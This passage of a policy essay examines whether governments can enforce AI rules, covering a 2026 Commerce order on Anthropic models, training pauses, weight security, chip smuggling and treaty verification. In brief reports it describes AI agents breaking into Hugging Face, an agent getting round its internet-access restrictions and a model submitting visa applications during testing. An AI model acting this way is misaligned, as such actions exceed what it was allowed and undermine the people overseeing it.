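Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, what would get the order lifted and who would decide. A department with a settled procedure could have answered most of these questions quickly.

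Commerce lifted the order in two stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers considered the reason for the shutdown weak.

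The company also promised to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic says it will also give officials earlier access to models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises may be the most useful result of the episode, because the government had too little capacity to judge models and used an order to get more. But they also make the testers partly dependent on the company they test.

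The events of June support the view that a state can be good at giving orders and bad at judgment. However, the poor judgment came at least partly from how the administration used its experts, so hiring more of them would not have fixed it. The government's ability to enforce its orders is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic objected but complied within five hours, and officials have not yet tried such an order on a developer that refuses.

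### Whether to keep the power

The administration influenced the next release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without a second letter. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about officials "picking the customers". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had the tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

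In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force, told The Information that the administration would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this is far too much discretion. It objects that no statute or threshold limits when the executive can pull a model, that officials need not publish their reasons, and that a company cannot appeal. A president could punish a developer for a model's supposed political bias and call it a security matter. Cato also points out that much of what people do with AI is speech, which the First Amendment protects. The worry is plausible in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply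 chain risk during their contract dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says that dispute had nothing to do with the June order.

Cato slightly overstates the point about appeals. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the constitution. A company also can't easily rebut reasons it hasn't seen. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left a court too little time to rule.

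The case for an emergency power starts from the fact that dangers can emerge after a model is released, and Congress cannot pass a law quickly enough to respond. *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, an article by the Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that Michael, in his interview with The Information, compared developers who call for regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car. The comparison is unkind but makes a valid point, because a company may sincerely want rules and still find reasons not to withdraw its newest product.

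Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that requires a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to limit this power, and the limits can also be too strict. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic shared with lawmakers set the bar for blocking a model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

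A reasonable compromise would let officials act immediately on suspicion but require them to give their reasons to the company and a judge within days. The order would lapse unless government testers confirmed the danger. This would answer most of Cato's objection while still letting officials act quickly. However, the government would need testers who could set aside other work and reach a conclusion before the deadline. The June dispute took 18 days to settle.

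### Stopping a training run

Halting a model's release is easier than halting its training, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Training takes place inside a data centre, and outsiders may not know about it. To stop it, a government would have to detect the training run, order the developer to end it, and check that the developer has complied.

Detection depends mostly on what companies disclose. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office, as part of a reversal traced in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Wiblin suggests that Congress ask the companies under oath which models they are training and with how much compute, a sign of how little officials routinely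 learn. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has told developers to report incidents. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Incident reports help, but they reach officials after something has gone wrong, and a run can be dangerous without producing an incident.

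An order to stop training would also need a legal basis other than export law, which concerns technology that reaches foreigners. An American developer that trains a model in an American data centre exports nothing, except perhaps through its foreign employees. The Commerce Department could bar those employees from working on the model, which might slow the company badly, but the rest of the staff could continue the training.

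Checking that a training run has stopped is harder still. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can stop a run and resume it elsewhere the next day. They can also split the work between data centres or describe it as something other than training. An inspector would need records of what the chips were doing, a way to tell whether the records were complete, and the right to return unannounced. Electricity use offers only a rough check, because a busy data centre may be serving customers rather than training a model.

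AI companies themselves decided to pause several training runs in August and September 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more training in late September after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and that the company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

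These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop when they want to and can survive a pause of a few weeks. They are weak evidence that a government could enforce a pause, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Companies would also find it much harder to keep to a year-long pause while rivals gained ground.

### Keeping the weights from foreign services

The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. As Reddie observes, the weights of such models stay in the United States and only access to them crosses the border, so the company could cut everyone off in an evening. Nobody can cut off access to a stolen copy this way, and whoever holds it can run it without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards and train it further.

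*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the standard description of what protecting model weights requires. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
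| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels require measures that any well-run company would recognise, such as giving fewer people access, keeping fewer copies, and monitoring staff and networks better. The higher levels require isolating the weights and using specialised hardware. In 2024 the RAND team thought SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

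A company could not reach SL5 through spending alone, even if it matched the attacker's billion dollars. It can buy good security, but it doesn't know which methods a foreign intelligence service is reserving for its most valuable targets. Its own government's intelligence agencies may know. They can also investigate staff more deeply than an employer can and test the defences with attackers of comparable skill.

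The RAND study is now two years old, and later publications have mostly set goals. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced states. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. The SL5 Task Force has begun drafting requirements for the top security level. None of this shows that any developer has reached that level. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights, but he gives no evidence of a particular theft.

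The administration's position does not fit well with RAND's conclusion. Michael told The Information that he worries about corporate espionage but would rather companies become more vigilant than have the government take more control. That is sensible up to about SL3, where most of the work is ordinary diligence, but at the highest security levels a company needs things that only a government has. He also said that foreign employees carry some risk, but frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, so excluding them would harm the companies. Vetting each person properly takes investigators and time.

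The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal civilian networks and advises the private owners of critical infrastructure, is the civilian agency that would give companies everyday help. Resignations, early retirements and dismissals cut its staff from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by early 2026. It went through 2025 without a Senate-confirmed director, and the administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut its funding by nearly $500 million.

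These losses probably matter most for attacks below the top level. CISA can warn companies about a new weakness in widely used software or help after a break-in, but the NSA and the FBI know more about foreign intelligence operations. The NSA does not publish its staffing, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it could spare for a handful of AI companies. They also cannot tell whether anyone has asked it to do so.

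## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Chip control relies on chips being physical objects, unlike model weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that chips have four properties that make them easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. They are also quantifiable, since officials can count them and calculate how much computing power they provide. Their supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest circuits.

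### What the four properties save, and for whom

Controlling advanced chips takes a government much less work than stopping people from using a published algorithm, which would require watching everyone with a computer. It can start with a short list of companies that already record what they make and who pays for it. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A small team that can read these companies' order records may learn more about world supply than thousands of customs officers could.

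The same concentration leaves most governments with little influence over supply. The United States can regulate a chip made in Taiwan because its export rules also cover foreign products that rely on American technology. Taiwan could withhold manufacturing, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines. Kenya has no supplier to instruct, so it can only regulate chips once they arrive. Chip control therefore probably needs less total state capacity than most other plans, but that capacity has to be in a few particular offices, above all one bureau in Washington. If that bureau stopped working, no other government could easily do its job. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of their approach, along with smuggling and cheaper training methods that would make chips matter less.

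The four properties also become less useful as chips move further from the factory. A crate of servers is much harder to notice than a data centre with 50,000 chips. Officials can calculate the computing power of the chips they find, but they can only estimate how many they have missed. A seller can refuse a buyer at the first sale, but after that the government needs staff to track the chips.

### A chip's way through the American system

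The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls. A company that wants to sell advanced chips abroad first has to work out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the chip, the destination and the customer. If so, it applies to BIS. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to Mondaq's summary of its annual report.

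Some export licensing policies need more staff than others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Case-by-case review takes more staff than refusing nearly everything, because approvals come with conditions that someone has to check. One condition limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Another requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised users cannot access the chips remotely.

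The chips then travel, usually inside servers and often through several companies. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all types of controlled goods. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia may never pass through an American port, so for much of this trade BIS depends on sellers' paperwork and on other countries' customs officers.

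End-use checks are the main way to find out whether goods went where the buyer promised. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, when a check can reveal a diversion but cannot prevent it. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS has about a dozen agents abroad, according to a summary by RedState, a conservative news site, of an article in The Atlantic of 24 November 2026. If these are the same officers, they averaged roughly 135 checks each in the year, or about one every two working days, and they had to check other goods as well as chips.

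A simple calculation shows what random checks can achieve. If officials check a share q of shipments at random, the chance that a buyer with n shipments faces at least one check is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If officials check 2 per cent of shipments and a buyer receives 20 shipments (both figures are illustrative), the chance of at least one check is about 33 per cent. A check may miss a diversion because the servers are still in place on the day of the visit, or because the inspector cannot tell who is using them. If a check uncovers a diversion half the time, the buyer's chance of being detected is about 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a buyer who takes everything in one shipment.

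Officials can do much better than this by choosing whom to check, but that requires analysts who can recognize a suspicious order. Late detection can also be useful. If investigators catch a repeat offender once, they can search the company's records for earlier shipments.

Those investigators are scarce. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents to cover all controlled goods, according to The Atlantic. In April 2026 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asked Congress for nearly $152 million in the fiscal 2027 budget to add 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Morning Honey's *Howard Lutnick reportedly used agents meant to stop AI-chip smuggling to China*. This would more than double the number of agents, at almost half a million dollars per new post.

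If an investigation gives the government reason to distrust a company, it can put the company on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company controlled goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will usually refuse. Listing a company is much quicker than a trial because officials do not have to prove a crime. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides on additions. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result.

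A listing also needs careful drafting. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports a dispute over the November 2026 listing of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the listing would have essentially no effect on the company's access to Nvidia's chips, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips. That seems right, though it leaves a possible gap for weaker ones.

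Criminal cases go to the Justice Department. Mondaq's *In The 'Strike Zone'* describes a joint strike force in which the department's prosecutors work with officials from Commerce, the Treasury and Defense. In the largest chip case so far, prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California server maker, in March 2026. They allege the three sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries. The company's co-founder denies the charges.

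Penalties under the export rules rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. This is a real achievement, but it is a poor measure of enforcement against chip smuggling. Of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, $95 million came from a single case against Cadence, an American company that had sold chip-design tools to listed parties in China. Cadence has an address and assets in the United States, but a middleman set up for one deal may have neither. In the earlier deterrence formula, a large fine that can't be collected has the same effect as a small one.

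### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a state-of-the-art chip in 2023. A newer chip counts as more than one, so the estimated number of physical chips is lower, between about 211,000 and 1.09 million. Epoch AI used two methods to reach these figures.

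| Method | Starting point | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips that went missing outside China | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Sellers in China's grey market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | A weighted blend of both | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion method starts with a list of allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form,

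total smuggled ≈ alleged amount × share that holds up ÷ share detected.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends heavily on the share of smuggling it assumes is detected. Its median for that share is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same set of allegations, the estimate is eight times as high at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

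For the resale method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Both ranges come largely from reporters who spoke to sellers. It then adds chips that Chinese buyers import without going through the market.

The two methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because they share some cases. Epoch AI also borrowed much of the resale model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank that had estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Customs data provide a more independent test. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of more than $3 billion is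 hard to dismiss, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

By the median estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. Buyers may have paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The controls therefore seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without coming close to cutting it off. That may be enough for a policy that aims to slow a rival, but a treaty that limits computing power would need to account for far more of the chips.

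Allegations about two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases. The Megaspeed figure is especially uncertain. It is the difference between the roughly 136,000 chips the company had imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If large diversions are typical, a bureau that handles a few big cases well could achieve more than one that inspects hundreds of small buyers. But large diversions may dominate the known cases only because they are easier to notice.

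### Chips that never enter China

Epoch AI's figures leave out chips that are in other countries but rented by Chinese companies over the internet. Such renting was generally legal until recently, so a company that the United States barred from buying 10,000 chips could rent them in Malaysia instead.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in or owned from China, Macau, Russia or about 20 other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in the export regulations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

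The rule also introduces licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with an American parent. It sets a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops do. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that was never enforced.

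Companies that rent out computing power now have to know who their customers are and who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this includes indirect ownership. BIS also interprets the rule to cover customers outside China that train models for a Chinese company. A cloud provider can see who pays and how many chips they use, but it may not know whom the work is for. Banks have had comparable duties for decades and employ large departments to carry them out, with mixed results.

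These checks continue after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can come under the rule if a data centre takes on new customers and passes the threshold, and the data centre then needs BIS's permission. Operators that already served such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

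Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, so the bureau does not have to prove what the exporter knew. This kind of rule helps a small agency a lot, because companies collect the evidence before any investigation starts.

But someone still has to read the evidence and notice when it is false. The bureau will receive more licence applications from countries that buy a lot of chips. Its officers abroad are used to checking whether equipment is in the right building, but they can't tell who is renting servers by looking at them. To find the real user, they would need contracts, payment records and usage logs, the right to see them in another country, and staff who can interpret them. Neither Congress nor the bureau could have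 created such a team in the three days between the rule's release and its effective date.

**Customs services in Southeast Asia.** The United States has no authority over foreign customs services, so the rule puts pressure on their governments instead. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List additions. To avoid this, a customs service would have to recognise AI servers, record who received them and notice if they left the country again. Malaysia's export figures suggest that much of this trade has gone unrecorded.

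Malaysia has started to respond. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a report in The Star that the government will also tell data centres not to host or serve the seven companies the United States has just listed. That instruction is fairly easy to follow because the companies are named. To find the next such company, the government would need customs analysts and some willingness to offend an investor.

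### Whether more agents would help

BIS lost a lot of experience while its job was growing. Four former officials told CBS News (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*) that up to 50 skilled staff had left over 18 months, including the bureau's leading specialists on chips, AI and diversion. Two of its most senior experts left shortly after Lutnick took over in February 2025. Several leadership posts are vacant. The officials also complained that Kessler wanted to make every decision himself, however minor, which would create a bottleneck even in a fully staffed bureau.

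The former officials mostly complained that they could not use the capacity they had, rather than that they had too little. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, one source counted 50 or 60 investigations that involved Nvidia chips and said that most came to nothing after repeated meetings between officials and Nvidia executives. The sources said investigators became so frustrated that they began to pass leads to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false". All four sources spoke anonymously, and nobody has published documents that would settle the matter.

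The Entity List provides evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries on 9 October 2025. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the next additions were Megaspeed and six other companies, in a rule that Commerce filed on 23 November 2026, about thirteen and a half months later, and scheduled for publication on 25 November. CBS News's later report gives the gap as 18 months, which does not fit these dates. Its earlier report says the last gap of a year or more was in 2008.

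Lack of staff does not explain this gap well. The October 2025 additions came eight months after the two senior experts left, and BIS counted 142 additions for all of 2025. A bureau losing staff would normally list fewer companies each month rather than stop altogether.

The Megaspeed case also suggests that a shortage of agents was not the problem. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises the government's timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The government took another 17 months to list Megaspeed, and did so only after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive caused a public scandal. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary,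 said that his department and others had supported restrictions but that Commerce "has the pen".

The delay over Megaspeed could have a more innocent explanation. The Justice Department took over the criminal case, and Simon's *The Chip Is Out of the Bag* cites a New York Times report that Commerce paused its own investigation at Justice's request. Prosecutors sometimes want a regulator to wait so that suspects don't learn what the government knows. But this would hardly explain the absence of every other company from the list.

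The administration may also have held back to protect its relations with China. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Simon, a critic of Lutnick who once advised Al Gore on domestic policy, also cites reports that Lutnick opposed new restrictions because they might start a trade war. Commerce denies that the confrontation in which he reportedly said this took place. If the reports are right, the administration lacked political will in the neutral sense, since a government may reasonably accept some chip smuggling to keep good trade relations. In that case, more agents still could not have produced more listings.

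The two explanations lead to different predictions about the 290 agents. If capacity is the problem, checks, cases and listings should all rise as the agents finish their training. In the sampling example, checking 5 per cent of shipments instead of 2 per cent would raise the chance of at least one check from 33 to 64 per cent. If will is the problem, the agents will open more investigations and the FBI will receive more leads, but few of the investigations will end in listings or penalties. The bureau's count of open cases would rise either way, so Congress would learn more from the time between a suspicious check and a decision.

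A third prediction is that if Congress pays for investigators but the bureau does not replace the chip experts it has lost, the new agents will probably spend much of their time on weak leads. An agent can interview a warehouse manager, but it takes a chip expert to recognise that an order makes no sense for the data centre that placed it.

Most plausibly, the government lacked the will to pursue the large smuggling cases it already knew about, but it also lacks the capacity to detect other smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that more than half of all smuggling goes unnoticed. More agents could therefore help even if the former officials are right about the blocked cases, provided that someone acts on what the agents find.

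According to The Atlantic, Commerce assigned some of the bureau's agents to Lutnick's personal security after members of his regular detail quit. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* puts the number at three or four at a time, or about 2 per cent of the force. The department says the arrangement was temporary and followed the most serious threats in its history. Losing so few agents would not explain dozens of stalled cases, but the reassignment does suggest that chip smuggling was not the department's first priority.

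The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, may be able to settle some of this because, unlike outside researchers, it can ask for the case files, which should show when each investigation stopped and who stopped it. In the summer of 2026 it found that BIS had not done enough to keep American goods from reaching China, Hong Kong, Belarus and Russia. On 20 November it opened an evaluation of how the bureau oversees advanced chips. House Democrats have started a separate investigation into whether Nvidia influenced the department, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

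## Keeping an international agreement

Export controls depend heavily on one bureau in Washington, whereas an AI treaty would need many governments to control what happens on their own territory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Each party would promise to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. National officials would have to do nearly all of this, because an international body can keep a register and send inspectors but has no police and cannot make anything a crime.

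### From signature to enforcement

A government that signs such a treaty usually has to write it into domestic law, because in many countries a treaty alone does not entitle an official to enter a company's data centre. This can be slow, even in a rich country that helped write the treaty. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and international inspectors first visited an American commercial chemical plant in May 2000, three years after ratification. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and stops inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

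The government then has to locate and declare its sites and chips. A ministry can order companies to report, but it also needs staff who can spot an incomplete report. Governments have had little practice at this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the UK and the Biden administration all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

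Inspectors need visas, escorts, secure rooms and a judge who will issue a warrant if a company refuses them entry. Someone also has to decide what they may see. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China does admit international inspectors to its chemical plants, so it probably objects more to losing secrets than to being inspected. Host officials would have to work out how to prove what a data centre is doing without revealing those secrets.

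If inspectors find a forbidden training run, only the host government can raid the building and prosecute the people responsible. It may not want to, since the offender could be the country's most valuable company or its own army. To respond to violations abroad, a government needs analysts who can tell a breach from a bookkeeping error, diplomats who can persuade other countries, and an office to run sanctions. In the United States, much of the sanctions work would probably fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is already short of chip experts.

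### Three designs and what they ask of governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. It proposes a coalition under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those from 10²². The ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's heaviest duties, and it would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

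Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The limit is low because of how quickly even a few chips could reach the agreement's computation thresholds. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second (an illustrative figure), 16 chips would reach the level that requires approval in only 18 days and the banned level in about five years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. National authorities would have to find every owner above the limit and notice if someone linked several small clusters together.

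The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues propose to verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. This restriction is probably the hardest to enforce, because work on a new algorithm can begin on a whiteboard and officials would have to know which ideas are forbidden. It also most needs limits, since a government could use it to watch scientists it dislikes. Scher and colleagues concede some risk of authoritarian abuse but consider it smaller than the risk on the current path.

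Scher and colleagues believe their design would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They admit that the political will does not exist, and propose stages for building up to the full agreement. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. They think a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The plan therefore also depends on how well other countries police themselves, or on how hard the coalition can press them.

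In Ansari's summary, the British researcher Haydn Belfield divides the work among four institutions: domestic regulation based on compute, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. Only the agency would be an international bureaucracy in the usual sense.

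The idea of such an agency predates both plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a draft moratorium, and noted that the UN secretary-general supported an AI body similar to the IAEA. Just Security's version would also copy the IAEA's bargain, in which countries accept limits in return for access for peaceful purposes.

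The table marks the clauses that need a capable state. The last two columns are judgements based on the steps above.

| Clause | Where it appears | What national officials must do | Could outsiders do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | MIRI; Belfield's domestic regulation | Read compute records, approve runs, stop illegal ones | They could detect some large sites |
| Chips only in monitored facilities | MIRI | Find owners, search premises, seize chips | Hardly |
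| Limits on research | MIRI | Interview scientists, protect whistleblowers, prosecute | Hardly |
| Tracking new chips | MIRI; probably Belfield's chips agreement | Check factory records, sales and customs data | Partly, at the few companies that make them |
| International inspection | MIRI; an agency like the IAEA | Keep accurate accounts, admit inspectors, answer questions | Yes, but they need accounts to inspect |
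| Joint development | Belfield's partnership | Vet staff, protect weights, manage contracts | Only a few allies could |
| Pressure on countries that refuse | MIRI | Gather intelligence, enforce sanctions | Yes, if they are powerful |

### The nuclear bookkeepers

Proposals for an international AI agreement draw comparisons with the IAEA, whose inspectors depend on records kept by each country. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972 for countries without nuclear weapons, each state must maintain its own system to account for and control nuclear material. Plant operators measure their material, a national or regional authority collects their reports, and inspectors verify the reports against what they find at the plant.

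For each plant and period, the accounts produce a figure called material unaccounted for:

M = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock).

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, but measurement errors mean it rarely is. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and their own samples.

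In the early 2020s the IAEA had about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year. Its inspectors carried out around 3,000 verifications a year, or about eleven each, although they often travel in teams. The American export control officers in the previous section averaged roughly 135 checks each. The IAEA can work at its pace partly because others have already counted the nuclear material.

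Where the national system is poor, inspectors have to take more measurements themselves and take longer to reach a conclusion. The IAEA has complained for years in its annual reports that some states have no safeguards authority and that others have one that lacks legal power, technical skill or independence from the plants it oversees. The agency sends advisers and trains officials, but it cannot run the accounts for these states. If it cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any penalty.

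Weak accounting does limited damage in the nuclear system because most countries have little nuclear material to account for. About a hundred have so little that the IAEA suspends many of its routine requirements for them. An AI agency enforcing MIRI's limit of 16 chips would not have this advantage, because almost any country with a large university might have chips to declare.

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers. The accounts ought to balance exactly, but in practice they may be far off. Nvidia, for example, counted 37 per cent fewer chips at Megaspeed than the company had imported. Even a small gap could matter. If a country declares 500,000 chips (again an illustrative figure) and 1 per cent are missing, those 5,000 chips could reach MIRI's banned level in about six days.

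A capable state can also miss what its own scientists do. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that researchers at a state institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The government said it had learned of this only while preparing the broader declarations required by a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. The IAEA had designed the protocol after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it declared.

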